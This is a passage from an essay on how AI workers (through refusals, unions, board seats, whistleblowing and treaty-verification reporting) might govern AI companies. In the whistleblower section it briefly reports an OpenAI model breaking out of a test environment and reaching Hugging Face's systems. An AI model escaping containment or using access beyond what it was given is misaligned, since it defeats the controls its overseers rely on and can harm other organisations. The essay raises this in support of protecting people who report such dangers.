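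| No domestic mass surveillance (February 2026) | People in the United States | No |
| No killing without human oversight (February 2026) | Mostly people abroad | No |
| A personal right to refuse (DeepMind) | Nobody directly | Yes |

The signatories of the February letter asked their companies to prevent mass surveillance in the United States, but not in other countries. More than 100 of Google's AI staff sent Jeff Dean a separate letter that, in The Decoder's summary, objected to surveillance of "American citizens". Objecting only to surveillance of Americans is close to loyalty to the Constitution, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches but mostly does not protect foreigners abroad.

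The demand may be narrow for tactical reasons. Anthropic had already set the same limit, and American judges and members of Congress are more likely to defend Americans than foreigners. Some signatories may have wanted a wider ban but settled for one that could succeed. The demand is still evidence of which appeal they expected to work.

American surveillance law generally uses "U.S. person" to mean a citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation. Engineers on H-1B visas usually fall outside that definition. Unless OpenAI's contract defines the term more broadly, its amended promise may not cover some of the people who build its models.

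The demand about autonomous killing is different because the American military does most of its killing abroad, but people can also support this demand on purely technical grounds. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* presents the view that today's best systems cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous targeting. An engineer who objects for that reason might accept such weapons once they worked, but more accurate targeting would not satisfy a DeepMind employee who objects to the bombing of Gaza.

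The DeepMind campaign, by contrast, began with concern about one foreign country's army harming people in another. An organiser there told Steinhorn that Americans in the industry worry more about AI's risk to humanity as a whole than about contracts with war departments. That is one person's impression, but it fits the two sets of demands. Nationality may explain part of the difference, since London's researchers come from many countries and the American Constitution is not theirs to defend.

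### The objection that nobody elected the engineers

In a democracy, voters choose the people who decide on defence and can remove them, but they have no such power over AI researchers, who are few and well paid. If these researchers can decide which tools an elected government may use to defend the country, they have taken a decision that belongs to everyone. Altman made a related complaint about companies in March, when he said it was "bad for society" for them to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. OpenAI justified its contract partly by arguing that the people defending the United States should have the best tools.

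Refusal also raises a practical concern, because an army that builds its plans around a supplier needs to know that the supplier will not withdraw in the middle of a war. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a piece on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) takes this to be the central point of the September ruling. The judges were considering a company's restrictions, but a general might worry even more about a workforce that could change its position at short notice.

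If workers may veto military work, they may do so for any cause, including ones that people who sympathise with the DeepMind campaign would dislike. For example, engineers who thought that arming Ukraine only prolonged the war could refuse to maintain software that its army relied on to detect incoming missiles. Many supporters of No Tech for Apartheid would be appalled. Workers with scarcer skills have more leverage, and nobody can guarantee that they will be on the more humane side.

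One reply is that workers who refuse are not overruling anyone. Outside conscription, a government has no right to a particular person's labour. Liguori did not overrule the Pentagon by resigning, just as a voter does not overrule it by declining to join the army. The government can hire someone else, and so far it has. Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's drone work, and OpenAI signed an agreement when Anthropic would not.

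This reply is convincing for individuals, but it becomes weaker as refusals become more effective. If staff refused at all of the three or four companies with the best models, the government would have nobody else to hire, and the refusal would work much like a veto. Those who defend refusal on the grounds that it changes nothing cannot also recommend it as a way to govern AI. A possible middle position is that workers can delay the use of a technology and make it more expensive, which forces a public argument about it, but cannot prevent it.

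The objection also assumes that the workers and the government belong to the same democracy. Liguori is an Italian who lived in Britain and objected to what the American and Israeli armed forces were doing. Neither government had a mandate from her, and the people in Gaza and Iran whom the weapons might hit could not vote for either. Some political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some say in it. On that principle, winning an election gives a government only limited authority for what it does to people in other countries. Engineers don't represent those people either, but the objection is still much stronger against an American in California who refuses to work for the American army than against most of DeepMind's staff in London. Nationalists can still reply that such refusals mostly restrain democracies.

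Others argue that even an elected government must obey the law. The California ruling shows that this concern was reasonable, because a judge found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against a company over its terms. The employees who signed the brief were not trying to escape democratic control, since they asked a court to decide. But the appeal to law does not settle the main dispute, because the Pentagon's terms already exclude illegal uses, at least on paper. The signatories feared uses that might be legal, such as analysing the personal data that American agencies can buy from commercial brokers without a warrant. Anyone who wants to stop legal conduct needs a further argument, and the obvious democratic remedy is to ask Congress to change the law.

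That could take years, and the software is already in use. Many democracies have recognised that people should not have to act against their deepest convictions in the meantime. Britain allowed conscientious objection in 1916, in the middle of a war it might have lost. A democracy that can excuse a conscript from fighting can surely excuse a civilian from writing targeting software. But a conscientious objector asks only not to take part himself. This principle supports the DeepMind workers' demand for a personal right of refusal, but not the demand that Google cancel its contracts, because that would bind colleagues and customers who have no objection to the work.

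The best reply to the democratic objection is that voters often do not know what they are supposed to be deciding. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can check most of what the company says about its classified contract, and the public learned about the secret code in the Nimbus agreement only from a leak. Activists are not the only people concerned, as more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy specialists asked Congress to examine the threat against Anthropic. Employees are among the few people who could tell the public what a system does and how reliable it is.

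Workers also have limited knowledge of how their work is used. A researcher who improves a general model may not know what an army does with it. DeepMind's leaders repeatedly told staff that military customers used their work only for administrative purposes, and most of those staff could not check this.

Secrecy is also a better argument for letting employees speak than for letting them decide. An employee who warns legislators that a targeting system often misidentifies people helps the voters' representatives decide without taking the decision from them. Anyone who accepts the democratic objection should therefore want companies to drop their gag clauses. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration with those clauses at DeepMind. Google's promise to former staff in Britain helps, but it concerns criticism of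 the company. An employee who revealed details of a classified contract could still go to prison.

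## What role organised workers could have in governing powerful AI

Employees who refuse military work are trying to restrain companies that governments would rather use than restrain. Sydney Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, builds a general argument on this situation. It has roughly four steps:

1. States gain power from having strong AI companies at home.
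2. They therefore regulate those companies too weakly to prevent serious harm.
3. The people who build AI can change what their companies make.
4. If they had better ways to think together about the effects of their work, they would use that ability to reduce the harm.

Reis concludes that AI workers should act as a check on their companies, alongside regulation rather than instead of it.

Step 1 comes from international political economy, the study of how states and large companies compete for wealth and power. Reis gives the example of the internet, where most traffic passed through American companies. This let the United States watch other countries, so it preferred to exploit its advantage rather than negotiate common rules. The Pentagon's demand for AI it can put to "any lawful use" fits the same pattern.

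Step 2 is less well supported. A state that depends on powerful companies may also fear them, as Beijing showed when it tightened antitrust enforcement against its own technology giants. Step 3 relies mainly on Project Maven and the scarcity of AI talent, and Reis admits that resistance seems to have lessened since Maven.

Step 4 has the least support. Reis proposes that researchers and AI workers design tools together for reflecting on questions such as how a company's position serves different states. But an engineer could reflect carefully and decide that her country must win the AI race, or that her shares matter more.

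Reis also counts only researchers and engineers as AI workers, so data workers and chip workers have no part in governance under this argument. Nor does Reis address the problem that workers get many of their rights from the state, so a government that will not restrain AI companies may also refuse to let their staff do it. South Korea's labour ministry did roughly this in September 2026, when it excluded a company's decision to introduce AI from industrial disputes.

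### Agreements about how employers use AI

A collective agreement can bind an employer without any new law. Hollywood's screenwriters won such an agreement in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under it, studios may not credit AI as a writer or make writers use it, and must tell writers when material they are given came from AI. Dockers on the American east coast signed a six-year contract in 2025 that bars fully automated equipment. If an employer breaks such a clause, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, whose decision is usually final.

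These agreements mostly govern companies that use AI. The screenwriters' contract has no effect on what OpenAI builds, and it left open whether studios may train AI on scripts. Microsoft, which also develops AI, made an agreement in 2023 that likewise protects its staff's jobs rather than the public. It agreed to notify the union at its ZeniMax game studios when AI might affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if asked.

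A union at an AI developer could ask for more, such as a minimum number of safety testers or a rule that managers must give written reasons for overruling them. American law requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but not over decisions at the core of the business, and the British procedure is at least as narrow. The union would therefore need enough leverage to make the company discuss a subject it could lawfully refuse to discuss. Even then, the agreement would cover only one company, and a competitor without a union could release its model sooner.

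### Seats on boards and works councils

Employees elect half of the supervisory board at German companies with more than 2,000 staff, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. Dutch law gives the works council at large companies a strong say in choosing a third of the supervisory board. This matters for AI because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. American law gives employees of the country's leading AI companies no right to elect directors.

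Worker directors seem to change companies less than either supporters or opponents expect. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German firms founded just before and just after a 1994 reform that abolished employees' right to a third of board seats at new firms. Firms with worker directors paid about the same wages as those without and invested somewhat more. This answers the fear that worker directors would enrich staff at the company's expense, but it also suggests that a minority of seats gives workers limited influence.

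Worker directors may also fail to protect the public. Employees held half the seats on Volkswagen's board while the company sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. They may not have known, since directors depend heavily on what managers tell them. Directors elected by OpenAI's staff would presumably have supported Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in 2023. Seats for employees make a company more cautious only if the employees are more cautious than the shareholders, and employees paid in shares may not be.

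In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent, or an arbitration panel's decision, to introduce technology that can monitor how employees behave or perform. But in 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that an employer could let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the council's agreement, because the employer could not see what they did there. Multinationals can also have European works councils, with members from several countries, which come closer to what internationalists want. These councils have a right to be informed and consulted, but no veto.

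### Protecting people who report dangers

Workers can blow the whistle without a union or the support of most of their colleagues. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that existing law was little use to them because most American protections for private-sector staff cover reports of lawbreaking, and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal.

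A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and included contractors. California's SB 53 is much narrower. According to Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, the law covers safety warnings only about risks that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Few employees could have proved beforehand that such a breakout would be catastrophic. Winshell (2025) adds in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*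 that late amendments reduced the number of people the law protects.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to an AI provider, and officials can send them further questions without learning who they are. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, officials normally have three months to tell whistleblowers what action has followed, and the EU's protection against retaliation would not automatically cover such reports until 2 August 2026.

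Anonymity matters because retaliation is common. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of cases, and four of the 30 people received death threats. At least 87 per cent seemed to have moral motives, while money played a part in 27 per cent of cases. The sample excludes people who stayed silent and over-represents famous cases, so it cannot show how often employees report what they know. It does suggest that many whistleblowers act to help strangers and are harmed for doing so.

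Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting fine, as American financial regulators do, and giving foreign whistleblowers a special visa for informants. In AI, the visa would matter most to engineers on H-1B visas. The law protects whistleblowers poorly against dismissal, because an employer can nearly always find another reason for it. Unions could help by providing a lawyer and finding colleagues willing to testify, which would give the whistleblower a better chance of disproving that reason.

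### Reporting breaches of an international agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit powerful AI, each would want to know whether the other was cheating. Nuclear arms inspectors have often relied on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by their warheads. No comparable measurement yet shows whether an AI model is dangerous.

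Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check what a country does with large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on security features inside the chips or on devices attached to them, and most of that technology still needs development. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

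A programme would have to work even where the state watches its researchers closely. In the version Baker and colleagues outline, an AI company first declares what it has used its chips for, then regularly sends relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so that a person with something to report does not stand out. Each employee reads the declarations about their own work on a computer, while representatives of both sides stand where they cannot see the screen. Employees can report anything false, but may not hand over code or models. Inspectors would then look for independent evidence, and would pay a reward only if they found it.

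Different workers would know about different breaches. Researchers would know about a false description of a model, while builders, guards, electricians and purchasing clerks might know about a secret data centre. Few other proposals in AI governance could give workers outside research as important a role as researchers.

A simple calculation shows why numbers help. If n people know of a breach and each has a chance r of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

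P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If automation reduced the number of people to 20, that chance would fall to 18 per cent, so breaches could become much easier to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to report breaches, though somebody might remove that training.

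The formula assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do inside one organisation. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, for example, employed tens of thousands of people in breach of a treaty that took effect in 1975. The West had no detailed account from a senior insider until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. Most staff knew only their own part, and the state could punish them and their families.

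Inspectors have since gained more access to such people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at a facility. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's similar authority in countries that accept its stricter rules. Several proposals would also give whistleblowers asylum, including a draft US–Chinese treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But an offer of asylum does little for a Chinese researcher who needs permission to travel, unless the treaty also guarantees that he and his family can leave.

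Reporting breaches of an international AI agreement to inspectors requires much less solidarity than a strike does. One person in several hundred would be enough, and that person need not trust anyone abroad except the inspectors. It could succeed even if workers have few shared interests and no international organisation. However, that person would have to give foreigners evidence against his or her own government, which takes an unusually strong commitment. A patriot might be able to do this by reasoning that the government had signed the agreement and was breaking its word.

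### The new convention on platform work

Unions already have a formal vote on some international labour treaties. The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 and now a United Nations agency, writes treaties called conventions. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, so workers' delegates have a quarter of the votes.

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, its first treaty on work through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The American government voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it, according to MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu's *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*. The treaty covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation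 among the jobs it covers, and People Matters, a business news site, reports that the workers' negotiator Amanda Brown also named people who label AI training data.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to respect platform workers' right to organise and bargain, whether or not those workers count as employees. Platforms must tell workers when automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms them, and for a review if the platform withholds their pay or closes their account. They may also leave work that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, thinks this should protect an online worker who faces harmful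 content. But De Stefano advised the workers' side in the negotiations, and a government could easily read "imminent and serious danger" more narrowly.

The negotiators had to compromise on pay. Governments must guarantee the minimum wage to platform workers who are employees, but need only consider extending it to the self-employed, who include many data labellers. The law of the country where someone works should "preferably" govern the contract, but national law or an international agreement can set a different rule. Governments may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they explain why.

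The treaty's definitions may not clearly cover moderators at a company like Teleperformance. The treaty defines a digital labour platform as one that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate work that a client requests. An ordinary contractor with an office and supervisors might argue that it is not a platform. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* raises the related problem that employees in conventional workplaces may face the same automated control with different safeguards.

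The treaty takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it, and it binds only those that do. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that the country's unions met the labour minister in September to ask for ratification, but no country appears to have ratified it yet. The treaty could improve the lives of many people whose work makes AI possible, but it has no rules about what companies may build with that work.

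### Unions at the AI summits

Governments have discussed the dangers of powerful AI mostly at a series of summits, where unions have no vote. The first was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Beforehand, more than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and the AFL-CIO, complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most. The future of work became one of the main themes at the Paris summit in February 2025, where union leaders argued that workers should have a say in how employers introduce AI and a share of the gains.

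The unions had gained a place on the agenda but little power over the outcome. Summit declarations are not binding, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the one in Paris. Unions have also concentrated on jobs and conditions, leaving control of the most powerful systems largely to governments, companies and scientists. A demand that companies protect staff who report dangers would connect the two subjects, because it concerns both employees' jobs and public safety.

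### Issues that unite workers and issues that divide them

Whole issues rarely pass or fail the test of a shared interest, because each contains options that would unite workers in different countries and options that would divide them:

| Issue | A choice on which workers abroad would mostly agree | An option that would divide them |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accidents | Safety tests in every country, or in none | One country slows down alone |
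| Workplace surveillance | A ban on secret monitoring, or no rule | Few that matter |
| Data work | A modest pay floor everywhere, or none | The work must stay in rich countries |
| Data centres | The same rules on power and labour everywhere, or none | Subsidies to build in one country |
| Export controls | Limits on both sides' chips, or a race | A ban on sales to one side |
| Taxes on AI profits | A share for every country, or nothing for workers | The producing country keeps the money |

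Surveillance is the easiest issue for workers to unite on across borders, because a ban on secret monitoring would help both Swedish and Congolese clerks. It would hurt people who write monitoring software, but there are few of them.

Catastrophic AI accidents threaten owners as well as workers, but owners gain more from taking the risk. Suppose that releasing a model a year early adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of death for everyone, earns a large shareholder $100 million and is worth $500 to an ordinary worker. American regulators value a statistical life at about $13 million, so by their standard avoiding that risk is worth about $13,000 to each person. The worker should want to wait, but the shareholder might well prefer the early release. A researcher with $5 million in shares could side with the shareholder, and a worker with a disease that AI might soon cure could reasonably want an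 early release too. Most workers in this example, though not all, therefore share an interest in caution, assuming that no rival would release the same model anyway.

Data centres divide workers within countries as well as between them. Electricians in Ohio and Malaysia each want the next data centre built near home. Their neighbours may worry more about electricity prices, and the Tech Workers Coalition has organised protests against data centres whose construction employs union members. Common standards for power, water and labour would stop companies from making regions compete to offer the weakest rules, but a region desperate for investment might still prefer to set lower standards.

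Export controls and taxes on AI profits are harder for unions in different countries to agree on, because one country's gain is more often another's loss. International labour organisations would probably hold together best if they left such subjects to their national members.

### The case for leaving it to governments

Some of the most serious risks may be impossible to control without an agreement between states. Only governments can close a data centre, restrict the sale of chips or admit foreign inspectors, and workers can't report breaches until there are rules. A treaty could also give both sides in the two-country game the assurance that workers lack. If engineers in one country stop work before there is a treaty, they might do harm, because their government would have less to offer in exchange for a rival's restraint.

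This argument is convincing about the order of events for a treaty on the most powerful systems, but workers still have something to do beforehand. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought American, British and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons, and they helped prepare the ground for the partial test ban of 1963. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes a similar task for AI researchers. But Soviet scientists attended with their government's permission, so Pugwash is a precedent for contact that states tolerate rather than for workers acting against their governments.

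Nationalists have a further reason to put governments first, which is that free unions exist only where the state allows them. If China's government gained a decisive lead in AI, it could pressure other countries to restrict their unions, which would hurt workers there far more than missing a pay rise. On this view, an American engineer who helps her country stay ahead is also protecting the labour movement.

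That argument is serious for export controls and military research, where slowing one side could change who leads. It is weak against a ban on secret monitoring, minimum pay for data workers or protection for whistleblowers, none of which would slow research much. It also depends on the winning state continuing to protect its workers once it no longer needs their labour. Some governments already resist unions' demands about AI, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

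### Whether unions would protect the public, and whether they have time

Union officers owe their jobs to their members, who usually want secure work and better pay. The dockers' ban on full automation protects their jobs at some cost to everyone who buys imported goods. Samsung's chip workers gain from rapid AI development as long as their bonuses depend on it, and a union of AI researchers might defend its members' company shares as firmly as any other union defends wages. There is no general reason to expect such unions to represent non-members.

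Unions have a better record where the same danger threatens their members and the public. In 1974 Karen Silkwood, a technician at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, gathered evidence about safety failures there for her union, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers. She died in a car crash on her way to give it to a journalist and a union official. Pilots' unions also have good reason to report faults in the aircraft their members fly. Most dangers from an AI company's systems threaten its staff no more than anyone else, so their union would have less reason to put safety ahead of pay. It could still protect the minority of members who want to speak out, which would require little sacrifice from the others.

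Time may be the most practical problem. The seafarers' federation campaigned for 55 years before it negotiated pay with international employers. The ILO's governing body put platform work on its agenda in 2023, and the resulting treaty cannot bind anyone before December 2027 unless ratifications have gone unnoticed. DeepMind's staff have been organising for almost two years and are still waiting for a ballot. If AI can do most skilled work within a few years, many such efforts will finish too late.

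Workers can gain some forms of influence quickly. OpenAI's employees brought back their chief executive within five days because they already had leverage and could all sign the same letter. A government could open an anonymous reporting office in months, and a company could drop its gag clauses this week. Reporting works best while AI companies still employ hundreds of people who understand what they are building. If a government waits until most research is automated, there may be too few people left to report problems.
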